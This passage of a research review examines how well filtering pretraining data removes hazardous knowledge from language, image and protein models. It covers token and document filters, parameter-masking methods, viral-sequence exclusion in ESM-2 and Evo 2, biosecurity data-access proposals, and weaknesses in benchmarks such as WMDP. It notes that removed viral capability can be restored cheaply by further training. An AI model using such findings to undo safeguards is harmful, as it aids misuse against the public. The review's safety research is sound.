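The second number, a slowdown of 7,000, is less exact than it looks. Rathi and Radford trained each model on an amount of text roughly proportional to its size, so the smallest model would have used about one nine-hundredth of the computing power of the largest. The number therefore probably comes from extending the curve to models smaller than any they trained. A model whose training data lacked a medical word will also assign that word a very low probability, which makes its predictions look bad whatever else it has learned.

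Still, the gap between 30 and 7,000 is so wide that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it. Poor document sorting doesn't seem to explain it either. On a scale that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, the document classifier scored 0.94 and the token classifier 0.89, each on a separate test. The more natural explanation is that a good document filter correctly keeps many documents that contain medical passages, and that models learn a lot from those passages.

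A second experiment, by Rathi and Radford, supports this. They trained models with 521 million parameters, filtering out between 3 and 50 per cent of tokens. When token filtering and document filtering hurt performance on medical text equally, token filtering hurt performance on biology less. If medical knowledge sat in documents that contained little else, token filtering would not have had this advantage.

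The result also held when models answered questions. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On everyday health questions that required a written answer, token filtering reduced correctness about tenfold, and document filtering reduced it less. One filtered model incorrectly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Because medicine is such a widespread subject, the experiment is stronger evidence that document filters miss scattered knowledge than that hazardous knowledge is scattered.

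### When the labels are wrong

To test how much classifier errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some token labels between medical and harmless. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and further increases had less and less effect. Most of the benefit of filtering therefore depends on having a very good classifier.

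They also found a partial remedy, which is to set the threshold so strictly that the filter removes nearly all the medical text, along with much of the other text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left, although they found that stricter filtering made models somewhat worse at everything. The remedy works because large models can learn from little text, but that ability would also help them learn from any medical text the filter missed.

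Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at picking out medical tokens than those trained on token labels. Token classifiers trained on a weaker classifier's labels were also more accurate than those labels, but document classifiers were not. Being able to use coarse or imperfect labels would help with hazardous subjects, where few people are qualified to label text and nobody could mark every word.

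A filter that misses 2 per cent of tokens at random leaves a little of the text on every fact, which may be too little for a model to learn the rare ones. If the errors are clustered, the filter can leave all the text on one fact in place. The experiments with random errors are therefore better evidence about common knowledge than about a rare fact in an unusual kind of document.

Knowledge that is common in the training data can survive a filter that misses many of the relevant documents. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 800 million parameters and tried to remove knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When half the labels were missing, so that the filter found only half the relevant text, the filtered models did as well on these subjects as an unfiltered model that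 had completed 85 per cent of its training.

Shilov and colleagues studied much smaller failures. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. Because they had translated the stories themselves, they knew which text was Spanish and could choose how much of it the filter missed. When the filter missed even a few per cent, the model became much better at predicting Spanish.

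A few per cent of the Spanish stories was a lot of text. Judging by the figures reported for larger misses, 1 per cent came to about 7 million tokens. A language is also an extreme example of repeated knowledge, because every story uses the same grammar and common words. If a fact appears in only 50 documents, a filter that misses 1 per cent of relevant documents will usually remove all 50. The Spanish test therefore shows that filters need extremely high recall for knowledge that every relevant document repeats, but it doesn't show that they need it for a rare fact.

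### Removing the neighbouring subjects too

One response to missed text is to remove related subjects as well. Shilov and colleagues tried this on English Wikipedia with models of 254 million parameters. They gave each article only its highest-scoring label from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so an article on a drug that also explained how cells work might be labelled medicine rather than biology. Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens.

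The narrow filter removed only the biology articles. The broad filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The model trained with the broad filter was worse at predicting biology articles than the model trained with the narrow filter, so the narrow-filter model had learned some biology from the articles in neighbouring fields.

Whether the broad filter was better than the narrow one depends on what a developer wants to keep. The broad filter removed more biology for a given level of performance on culture, geography and history. But the narrow filter removed more for a given level of performance on medicine, chemistry and the environment, because the broad filter had deleted those subjects too. The second comparison is the one that matters to a developer who wants a model to help chemists and doctors.

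The broad filter also did little to make the removal last. The researchers measured how much further biology training a model needed to predict biology as well as the unfiltered model, and the broad filter increased this amount by only about 8 per cent.

The Wikipedia results concern a whole school subject and measure only how well models predict text. Shilov and colleagues note that hazardous material probably makes up a smaller share of real training data, and that their models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP.

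### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Since finding every relevant document is so hard, Shilov and colleagues propose a method that tolerates some misses. Instead of keeping the unwanted text out, they train the model on it but try to confine what it learns to a small set of parameters, which they delete afterwards. They call the method Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the target domain. In the Spanish test this was one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to each other, and 64 of the 2,048 units in the other main part of the layer.
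2. When the model reads text that a classifier has labelled as belonging to the target domain, training changes only the reserved parameters.
3. When the model reads text labelled as harmless, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. When the label is missing or uncertain, training can change everything.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

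Missed documents fall under the fourth step, so the whole model could learn from them, but most of the learning ends up in the reserved part. Once those parameters have learned to handle Spanish, a new Spanish story changes them more, relative to their size, than an English one does. Researchers call this effect absorption.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much a model still learned from text the classifier missed. In one run, the classifier missed 20 per cent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is 0.7 per cent of the missed tokens, a ratio the researchers call leakage. A filter's leakage is 100 per cent by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

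On Wikipedia, the method needed 5 or 6 per cent more computing power to reach the same performance on general subjects. But the model knew less biology than with either filter, and it kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than with the broad filter.

Roland and colleagues tested a related method on a much larger scale, using models of up to 5 billion parameters with a separate removable module for each unwanted subject. When the labels were complete, deleting the modules worked about as well as filtering. When half the labels were missing, models with the modules deleted did as well on the unwanted subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 60 per cent of its training. Filtered models did as well as one that had completed 85 per cent. Deleting the modules was clearly more effective than filtering in this case, but the models still knew a good deal about the unwanted subjects.

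*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out that, unlike with filtering, a developer can also keep the full model for trusted users and release the reduced one. However, Roland and colleagues warn that perhaps no method can separate two capabilities that overlap substantially. If a fact about metals is equally relevant to bridge building and lens repair, confining it to the lens module would make the reduced model worse at bridge building.

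Starting after pretraining is harder because the knowledge is already in the rest of the model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied the same masking rule to a finished model. It found that the rule kept new text on the target domain out of the original parameters but didn't affect the knowledge already there. Adding two mechanisms to move that knowledge out reduced the study's measure of what remained from 68.4 to 64.3 per cent.

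*DETER* supplements filtering by using some of the removed medical documents, at regular intervals during pretraining, to train the model against predicting medical text. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 20 times as much further training on medical articles to match an unfiltered model's predictions as it did after filtering alone. This further training still used only about 0.01 per cent as many tokens as pretraining. The method can counteract missed documents only if its effect carries over to text that the classifier failed to recognise.

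### Unsafe images from a collection labelled safe

Even a filter that catches everything harmful may not be enough if a model can assemble the unwanted result from harmless parts. The clearest experiment on this comes from image generation. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on collections with different shares of unsafe images, such as images of violence, nudity and hate. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 90% of them intended to produce unsafe images, and used a classifier to judge the results.

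| Unsafe images in training | Unsafe images produced |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% (the original collection) | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Removing every image labelled unsafe from the original collection eliminated only about a fifth of the unsafe output. With ordinary prompts, all the models produced unsafe images about 1 per cent of the time or less, regardless of their training data.

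To test whether the model produced unsafe images because the classifier had missed some in the training data, Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged. The model trained on the rest still produced unsafe images 13.6 per cent of the time. The original training images were computer-generated, so the researchers also tried real ones from the web. When they filtered these with the original classifier alone, the rate was 23.1 per cent, compared with 16.6 per cent for the computer-generated images.

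Another possible source is the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers for the image model. It had already been trained, so filtering the images didn't affect what it had learned. Replacing it with one trained for safety reduced the rate to 9.6 per cent. The researchers conclude that much of the rest probably comes from the image model's ability to combine safe elements into unsafe scenes.

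They reach this conclusion mainly by ruling out other explanations, and didn't trace any unsafe image back to the safe images that contributed to it. The exact rates are also uncertain, since the four classifiers' figures for the same model ranged from 9.2 to 19.3 per cent. But the differences between categories fit this explanation. Unsafe training images had the strongest effect on nudity and sexual content, where a model has to learn what something looks like, and no clear effect on hate and self-harm, where the meaning often depends on how ordinary things are arranged.

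This resembles the lighthouse example, where a model can infer the warning about rock-hard cement from other facts. The comparison is limited, because an image counts as unsafe if it looks unsafe, while technical instructions have to be correct. Combining familiar elements is therefore probably much easier in pictures than in chemistry.

The experiment also suggests that missed documents are better measured as a share of the corpus than as a total. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to unsafe output 26.2 per cent of the time in a collection of 1 million, but only 20.6 per cent in one of 8 million. In a separate test, training for twice as long with the same share of unsafe images made almost no difference. This agrees with the planted-fact experiments, in which a fact's frequency relative to other text mattered more than the number of copies. A thousand missed documents should therefore matter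 less in a larger corpus, if the model stays the same size.

### Larger models and missed documents

Developers usually enlarge the model as well, and the evidence on how this affects filtering seems to conflict. Larger models can learn facts from fewer exposures, so each missed document should matter more, and Shilov and colleagues conclude that larger models need more accurate filters. But Rathi and Radford found that both document and token filtering became more effective as models grew. Roland and colleagues also found that filtering became more effective with model size, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

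Much of the conflict disappears once "more effective" is defined. Both groups compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. In an invented example, a small unfiltered model answers 40 per cent of the questions on a subject correctly and its filtered counterpart 30 per cent, while a large pair scores 80 and 45 per cent. The gap grows from 10 points to 35, so filtering looks more effective, but the large filtered model still answers more questions correctly than the small filtered one. Rathi and Radford's filtered models likewise got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

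Roland and colleagues suggest a reason for the growing gap. A small model trained on a virology paper mostly learns how English sentences and scientific articles work, which it can learn just as well from other text. A larger model has already learned this, so more of its improvement comes from the virology itself, which a filtered model has little chance to learn.

Marosi and Antal's experiments make it possible to separate the contribution of the missed text from that of everything else. They trained models to predict moves in chess games, but withheld training on most or all of the positions in which a player is in check. They then measured a model's odds of choosing a legal escape over a move that leaves the king in danger, meaning the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second. For models that predict other positions equally well:

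odds with filtering ÷ odds without filtering = (f + τ) ÷ (1 + τ)

Here f is the share of the relevant examples that remain in training, which for a filter is 1 − recall. The other term, τ, is how much the rest of the data teaches about the skill, relative to the skill's own examples. As the models improved, τ fell from about 0.15 to about 0.0145. For a filter with 98 per cent recall, f is 0.02, which gives:

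| | Weaker models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| τ | 0.15 | 0.0145 |
| Odds compared with an unfiltered model | 15% | 3.4% |
| Part of those odds due to missed examples, f ÷ (f + τ) | 12% | 58% |

By this formula, both sides of the apparent conflict are right. As the models improve, the filtered model falls further behind the unfiltered one, and a larger share of its remaining ability comes from the examples the filter missed. Better filter recall would therefore make little difference to a weak model but could halve the remaining ability of a strong one.

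The formula worked well for chess and for a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of capital cities. It was less accurate for several other skills until the researchers adjusted it to the data. It also treats every missed example as equally useful, but clustered misses in real text would not be equally useful.

Even when τ is low, a model can learn something from the rest of the data. Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games in which no check ever occurs. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the player's move above all other legal replies 65 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models trained on checks. They had learned what a good move looks like, but often ranked illegal moves that ignored the check even higher.

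This may be why more advanced models learn a withheld skill so quickly when the missing data return. In most of Marosi and Antal's experiments, better models needed less of the withheld data. Rathi and Radford saw a similar trend in medicine, where larger filtered models caught up with unfiltered ones after a smaller share of the original training. The gap in test scores between filtered and unfiltered models can therefore widen even as the removal becomes easier to reverse.

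These results don't settle what happens in the largest models. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few samples a filter misses. The experiments also measured whole subjects or skills, where a filter leaves many examples behind. A large model might learn a single rare fact long before its average score on the subject changes. Researchers could test this by planting facts in different numbers of documents, running a realistic filter, and checking which facts models of several sizes still learn.

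## Removing viral data from protein and genome models

Text filters use a passage's wording to classify whether it contains unwanted knowledge, and their mistakes make the results harder to interpret. Models trained on biological sequences allow a cleaner test. Biologists write a protein's chain of amino acids as a string of letters and usually record which organism it came from. To keep a model from learning about viruses, researchers can remove every sequence labeled as viral.

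Protein models are trained much like language models, by predicting hidden amino acids from the rest of a protein sequence. A model that does this well has learned which combinations of amino acids occur in nature, so it can also estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein, or which parts of the chain touch when it folds. Genome models do something similar with the letters of DNA. These abilities are useful in medicine, but they could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

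### The ESM-2 experiment

The most detailed test is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published with several partners in October 2026. The researchers trained ESM-2-type models from scratch on about 49.5 million protein sequences, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they compared filtered models with an otherwise identical unfiltered one.

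Removing all viral proteins took out only 0.88 per cent of the sequences. The researchers then tested three abilities on viral proteins:

- Predicting a hidden amino acid. The table gives the fall in the probability that a model typically assigned to the right one, converted from the study's error measure.
- Ranking mutations by their effect. The score is the correlation with laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation.
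- Predicting which distant parts of a protein touch. The score is the percentage of predicted contacts that are real.

| Parameters | Probability of the right amino acid | Correlation for mutations | Correct contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 7% lower | 0.02 lower | 1.6 points lower |
| 650 million | 12% lower | 0.07 lower | 1.7 points lower |
| 3 billion | 16% lower | 0.12 lower | 2.8 points lower |

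At 8 million parameters, the first measure fell by less than 1 per cent. The drop in the mutation score was statistically clear only for the two largest models. On non-viral proteins, the first two abilities hardly changed, and the two largest filtered models got slightly better at predicting contacts.

As in text models, the gap grows with model size because the filtered models improve more slowly. Between the smallest and largest models, the mutation score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved by almost the same amount.

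Some knowledge about viruses evidently came from non-viral proteins. In the two largest models, filtering worsened predictions of a mutated viral protein's stability less than it worsened predictions of how well the protein functions. Stability probably depends more than function does on chemistry that all proteins share. The comparison is rough because different sets of laboratory tests measured the two properties.

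The researchers trained each model only once and stopped at 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The gap was still growing at that point, so longer training would probably have made filtering look more effective. They also warn that nobody knows how to convert these scores into a level of biological risk.

### Where the loss was concentrated

The study also compared narrow filters with broad ones, which bears directly on whether the knowledge is concentrated. These are the results for the 650-million-parameter models, averaged over all the viral test proteins:

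| What the filter removed | Share of sequences | Probability of the right amino acid |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 0.11% | 10% lower |
| All viruses | 0.88% | 12% lower |
| All viruses and similar proteins from other organisms | 4.8% | 15% lower |

On the study's own error measure, the narrowest filter did about 63 per cent as much damage as the broadest, while removing about one forty-second as many sequences. That resembles the result of O'Brien and colleagues' light text filter, which removed about 61 per cent of their model's above-chance score. But the test proteins favour the narrow filter, because human-infecting viruses supplied 43 per cent of the viral test proteins, compared with about 13 per cent of the viral sequences in the training data.

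The loss also varied widely among human-infecting viruses. When the filter removed all viral proteins, the probability of the right amino acid fell by about 30 per cent for viruses not on official lists of dangerous pathogens, about 7 per cent for viruses on those lists, and less than 1 per cent for one common virus that the researchers tested separately.

A single virus family accounted for about 77.5 per cent of the loss in the largest model (counting only families with at least 20 test proteins). It was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the mutation score fell, and it was also the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. Losses tended to be larger for families that the models had predicted better before filtering, so a small loss may mean only that the model already predicted that family poorly.

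About 12,700 training sequences, or roughly one in 3,900, came from this family. The researchers didn't train a model with only those sequences removed. However, when they removed some virus families and kept others, performance dropped mainly on the removed families. Most of the lost knowledge therefore likely came from a tiny part of the corpus.

Some of the knowledge was outside the virus families that infect humans. With those families already gone, removing the other viruses and similar non-viral proteins further worsened predictions for human-infecting viruses. Organism labels are therefore a good but incomplete guide to where the knowledge is. Cells carry some genes that came from viruses or share an ancestor with viral genes, and a model can learn from those too.

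### ESM3-open and Evo 2

Two developers had already left viral data out of models they released openly. One of these models is ESM3-open, a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters. According to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developer removed data related to viruses and to some proteins of organisms on a US government control list, and filtered potentially harmful keywords out of the part of the model that describes what proteins do.

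The developer also trained an unfiltered version of the model with the same computing power. Filtering reduced the correlation for mutations in viral proteins from 0.28 to 0.17, about the same as a standard table of amino-acid substitutions, which uses no information about the protein family. For other proteins, the correlation went from 0.46 to 0.45. The drop of 0.11 for viral proteins is close to the drop in the largest ESM-2 model, which makes both results more believable. Accuracy in predicting the shapes of viral proteins fell much less, from 0.60 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the developer tested only one filter at one size, the comparison can't show which of the removed sequences mattered.

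Evo 2 is a genome model with up to 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025), Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that they kept viruses that infect bacteria in the training data but left out those that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The finished model predicted the excluded genomes poorly, and its scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses work. When the researchers tried to make it produce such proteins, its output was essentially random.

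These failures look more complete than those of the ESM models, but Brixi and colleagues report no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much the exclusion contributed. Evo 2 might have been weak on these viruses anyway, just as the unfiltered ESM-2 models were weak on several virus families. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, provides some indirect evidence that the missing data mattered. It cites work in which Evo 2 got better at predicting human-infecting viruses after further training on other viruses of that kind. This shows that the data help, but not how good an unfiltered Evo 2 would have been.

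### When the removed data stay public

Further training on the removed viral sequences restored the performance the ESM-2 models had lost, and cost about 80 US dollars for the largest model.

If a small set of sequences carries most of the knowledge, a developer can remove it cheaply, but so can anyone with the same set restore it. The estimate of 80 dollars excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, which the researchers consider reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are already public. When the data is public, filtering mainly protects against people who lack the skill or motivation to train a model further. It would protect against more people if they couldn't get the data.

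Filtering viral data out of one open model also matters less if another open model has no such filter. ESMC, a later family of ESM models, was trained on data that included viruses. According to Biohub's *ESMC 6B*, the documentation for the largest version, the model was released openly after a risk assessment. Biohub blocks keywords and sequences related to controlled pathogens on its own website, but those blocks don't apply to a copy running on someone else's computer.

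### Proposals to restrict a small class of data

Several proposals from 2026 would therefore control the data before any developer can train on them. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues set out five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers data that could teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Level 2 covers data on what makes viruses dangerous to animals, and level 3 covers data on what makes them dangerous to people. Level 4 covers data on variants of possible pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural ones.

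The controls get stricter with each level. At level 1, data providers would keep records of who uses the data and watch for unusual activity. Level 2 would add checks on users' identity. At levels 3 and 4, approved researchers would run their code on a secure computer system and could take away only results that had passed a check. An independent board would write the rules, which would apply to private laboratories as well as publicly funded ones.

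Some of the same people proposed the system in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with their co-author Jassi Pannu, estimates that the system would affect 1 per cent of biological data.

A restriction this narrow makes sense only if the knowledge is concentrated. Bloomfield and colleagues explicitly assume that a model needs data from human-infecting viruses to make good predictions about them. They also assume that measurements of what a virus does matter most, because biology is too noisy for a model to infer this from genomes alone. They add that the levels will need revising if models can generalise well enough from large amounts of sequence data, and that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone.

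The ESM-2 results support the first assumption, since sequences from other virus families were a poor substitute for the missing ones. They support the second less well, because the unfiltered models learned to rank mutations in viral proteins, though far from accurately, without training on any laboratory measurements. Some of the ability that the proposal associates with its higher levels can therefore come from level 1 data.

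There is also evidence that useful measurements are scarce. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a post about a report from the US National Academies, notes that well-curated biological datasets are rare outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures. Data that are expensive to produce and come from few laboratories are much easier to control than data that everyone already has. For that reason the framework covers only newly created data, so it would not restrict the public sequences that restored the ESM-2 models.

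Critics dispute both the benefits and the drawbacks of removing viral data. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a review of the debate, reports that some experts doubt that excluding pathogen data would do much to limit dangerous abilities, because design methods often use unrelated or widely available data. If they are right, the hazardous knowledge is not concentrated in pathogen data. The ESM-2 study is evidence against the strongest form of this view, but it tested prediction, not design.

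Other critics in the same review worry about slower science and weaker international cooperation. The World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but this would help only after officials had recognised the outbreak and acted.

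Sorting data by organism is open to challenge. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* argues that lists of pathogens are a poor basis for oversight, since biotechnology increasingly uses parts of some organisms to give new traits to others. It recommends testing models for dangerous abilities instead, but *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that private or state-held datasets could give models abilities that are hard for outsiders to assess.

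Controlling access to models could work even if hazardous knowledge were spread across all of biology, but not for models that people can already download. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes sorting tools by risk and checking who uses the riskier ones.

### Why text is different

Similar proteins usually have similar letter sequences, so the ESM-2 researchers could search for proteins that resembled viral ones and remove them, even when they came from other organisms. Their training data also included only one representative of each group of similar sequences, so it contained little repetition. Nobody can clean text this way, because paraphrases of a fact may share hardly any wording. Text also has no labels for the facts it contains, whereas a protein filter mostly has to check one field in a database.

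A language model can also sometimes work out a fact from general principles. The protein models did this only to a limited extent, and their training data included no textbook explaining why one virus differs from another. Even so, larger filtered ESM-2 models were better at predicting viral proteins than smaller ones. A text filter has to handle worse labels and far more repetition, so it will probably leave more for a large model to learn from.

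## What tests of hazardous knowledge measure

Most of the evidence on filtering hazardous text consists of average scores on WMDP, which can't show whether a model lost rare or common knowledge. Suppose half the questions on a lighthouse test are about widely repeated facts, such as the brass frame, and half are about facts from a few documents, such as the putty recipe. After filtering, a model's score falls from 80 to 60 per cent. The model may have dropped from 70 to 30 per cent on the rare facts and stayed at 90 on the common ones, or it may have dropped from 90 to 50 on the common facts and stayed at 70 on the rare ones.

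WMDP's biology questions mix history and general laboratory technique with the results of particular experiments. This mixture matters less for the strongest models, because a model that gets nearly everything right must have learned both kinds of fact. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, leading models have quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests related to biological risk. But the models in filtering experiments are much weaker, and their scores could come from almost any combination of the two kinds.

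### Guessing the answers to WMDP

O'Brien and colleagues found that someone who knows no biology can get 46 per cent of WMDP's biology questions right by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent by guessing randomly. The question writers probably added details to the right answers to make them strictly true, and had less reason to do so for the wrong ones. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 52.8 per cent on the same questions, less than seven points above the longest-answer rule.

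The three larger models used to find the 405 guessable questions scored between 50 and 55 per cent when shown only the answer options. If three models guessed at random, all three would answer correctly on only about 20 of the 1,273 questions, so most of the 405 must contain clues to the answer.

Dropping those questions leaves 868, which form the first corrected set. This set seems to control fairly well for clues in the options. Judging by their overall scores, the same three models would get only 27 to 34 per cent of the 868 right without seeing the question. Clues that these three did not use might still help a different model.

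The correction may also change which facts the test covers. Strict filtering lowered the score on the 405 guessable questions from 73 to 49 per cent, compared with a drop of roughly 8 points on the other 868. If models had answered the guessable questions only by picking the longest option, removing biology text should have made little difference. Some of these questions therefore probably test knowledge, since a model can answer them by identifying the only true statement of the four. Facts that three models can all identify as true are likely to be common ones, so the 868 may lean towards rarer facts. The larger drop could also have occurred because models learn from biology papers what a right answer usually sounds like.

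O'Brien and colleagues used the second corrected set, of 1,076 questions, for their fill-in test. They left out 197 questions that make sense only when the options are shown, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. In that test, a model can't compare options or rule any out, and long answers have no advantage. The set still includes at least 208 of the 405 guessable questions, but their clues should matter less in this format.

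In the fill-in format, the probability a model gives an answer depends partly on the wording, so a true answer in unusual words can get a lower probability than a false one in familiar words. This is one reason a filtered model that scores at chance may still have some weak knowledge.

### Separating hazardous questions from ordinary science

Both corrections deal with how a model arrives at an answer. In *FUSE*, a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead sorted the questions by what they are about. They took 3,773 multiple-choice biology and chemistry questions from two science benchmarks and a set of Chinese college entrance exams. A language model helped label the questions, and people decided the borderline cases.

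Of the 3,773 questions, 304 were specific to a hazard, including 138 that came closer to something a person could use. The remaining 3,469, or 92 per cent, tested the general science that someone would need to learn first. A high score on the whole set is therefore mostly evidence that a model knows ordinary chemistry and biology.

Jin and colleagues tested 12 commercial models released between 2023 and 2026. On the 304 hazard-specific questions, the models scored on average 3.8 percentage points lower than on the full set. The largest drop was 7.3 points, and one model scored 1.3 points higher. Jin and colleagues report no separate score for the narrower group of 138 questions.

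The mix of subjects accounts for nearly all of the 3.8-point drop in accuracy on the hazard-specific questions, so the drop is weak evidence that hazardous facts are rarer in training data. Of the 304 questions, 265 are about chemistry, where most of the models scored lower. Average accuracy across the 12 models was about 80 per cent in biology and 71 per cent in chemistry. With those averages, any group of questions with the same mix of subjects would score about 3.4 points below the full set, whether or not they concerned hazards. For biology, the subject of most filtering experiments, the comparison rests on only 39 questions.

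Even a clear gap wouldn't show which kind of fact is rarer, because the labels describe how a fact could be used. Some hazard-specific facts may appear in every encyclopedia, and some prerequisite science may appear in only one advanced textbook. The sorting is more useful for comparing models. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the 304 questions as on the full set, which suggests that a general science test is a reasonable guide to which of two models has more hazardous knowledge.

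### Reporting scores by how common a fact is

A frequency-aware evaluation reports a model's results separately for facts that appear in few training documents and facts that appear in many. Researchers already do this for general knowledge, as Kandpal and colleagues did with trivia questions. *NanoKnow* improves on counting shared names by having a language model check that each matching document answers the question. It sorts questions into four groups, those with 1 to 5, 6 to 20, 21 to 50, and more than 50 such documents. Most questions have 20 or fewer, and accuracy more than doubles from the group with the fewest documents to the group with the most.

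Accuracy also tended to rise with frequency when the prompt included a text containing the answer, so part of the difference may come from something other than memory. For example, questions about common facts may be easier to understand, or a model may extract answers more accurately from texts about things it learned in training.

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of hazardous knowledge, or even of proxy knowledge such as WMDP's, that breaks down results by how many training documents state each fact. Such an evaluation could help explain why O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered model kept more than half of its above-chance score on multiple-choice questions. If its correct answers were mostly about facts that hundreds of the remaining documents state, the filter probably missed too much text. If it did equally well on facts that no remaining document states, it was inferring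 the answers or guessing them from the options. The breakdown could also show that a filter removes nearly all rare knowledge, even when the average score barely changes because most of the questions are about common facts.

Outsiders can't count the relevant documents for the strongest models because the training data is closed. They can count them for models with public training data, but those models are weaker and may have learned so few of the rare facts that a filter would have little to remove.

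The other obstacle is that the list itself would be sensitive. A table of hazardous facts with a document count for each would show which facts are hardest to find, and so where the list would save someone the most work. To check the counts, the researchers would also need to keep a record of the matching documents, which would be even more sensitive.

The closest existing substitute sorts knowledge by how many people have it. World-Class Bio is a set of 96 questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, about biology that only a handful of specialists know. Models have to write their answers, so they can't guess from a list of options. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model, OpenAI's flagship in mid-2026, a score of 68 per cent, about nine points above its predecessor.

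Knowledge that few people have may still appear in many documents, and some of the questions require reasoning or experimental design. Still, given the result, it is hard to argue that leading models have learned only what textbooks repeat.

### Questions about practical know-how

Some knowledge may not be in any single document. An experienced scientist can often tell why an experiment failed by drawing on years of small observations that nobody collected in one place. SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 to measure this kind of knowledge. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories and leave out overtly hazardous material.

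Guessing works much less often on this test than on WMDP. A model has to pick out every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10, so a blind guess is right between one time in 16 and one time in 1,024, depending on the length of the list.

Expert virologists with internet access scored about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent in 2025, better than 94 per cent of the experts. SecureBio measured 52 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken the test. It measured about 54 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

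The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look up anything they liked, so most of the answers can't be easy to find on a single page. The models may have put the answers together from many partial accounts, such as methods sections and discussions of failed experiments. Or they may have read an obscure page that the experts didn't find in time. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations. Filtering out the obscure page would keep a model from learning the answer in the second case but would do very little in the first.

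The test also can't measure know-how that nobody can put into words, because each question needs a written answer that other experts accept. It can show that a model gives correct advice about putty that won't set, but not that someone following the advice could reset a prism.

### What novices can do with a model's help

A model's knowledge matters for misuse only if someone can use it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on difficult problems they could solve at a computer. Ten had no science background and alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most did one coding task under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

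The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. Their accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent with only the internet and 27.7 per cent with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

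The AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets of tasks. Novices scored 58 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it, which the researchers consider statistically similar. They had given everyone the published paper on which this set was based, and they suggest that the task therefore became interpreting a paper rather than searching the literature. If so, much of the benefit of a model comes from finding and combining written knowledge, and a model helps less once a person has the right document. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

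The participants knew whether they had access to AI, and a few found some of the questions online. The study involved no laboratory work, and the researchers call its relevance to real laboratories an urgent open question.

### What happened in a laboratory

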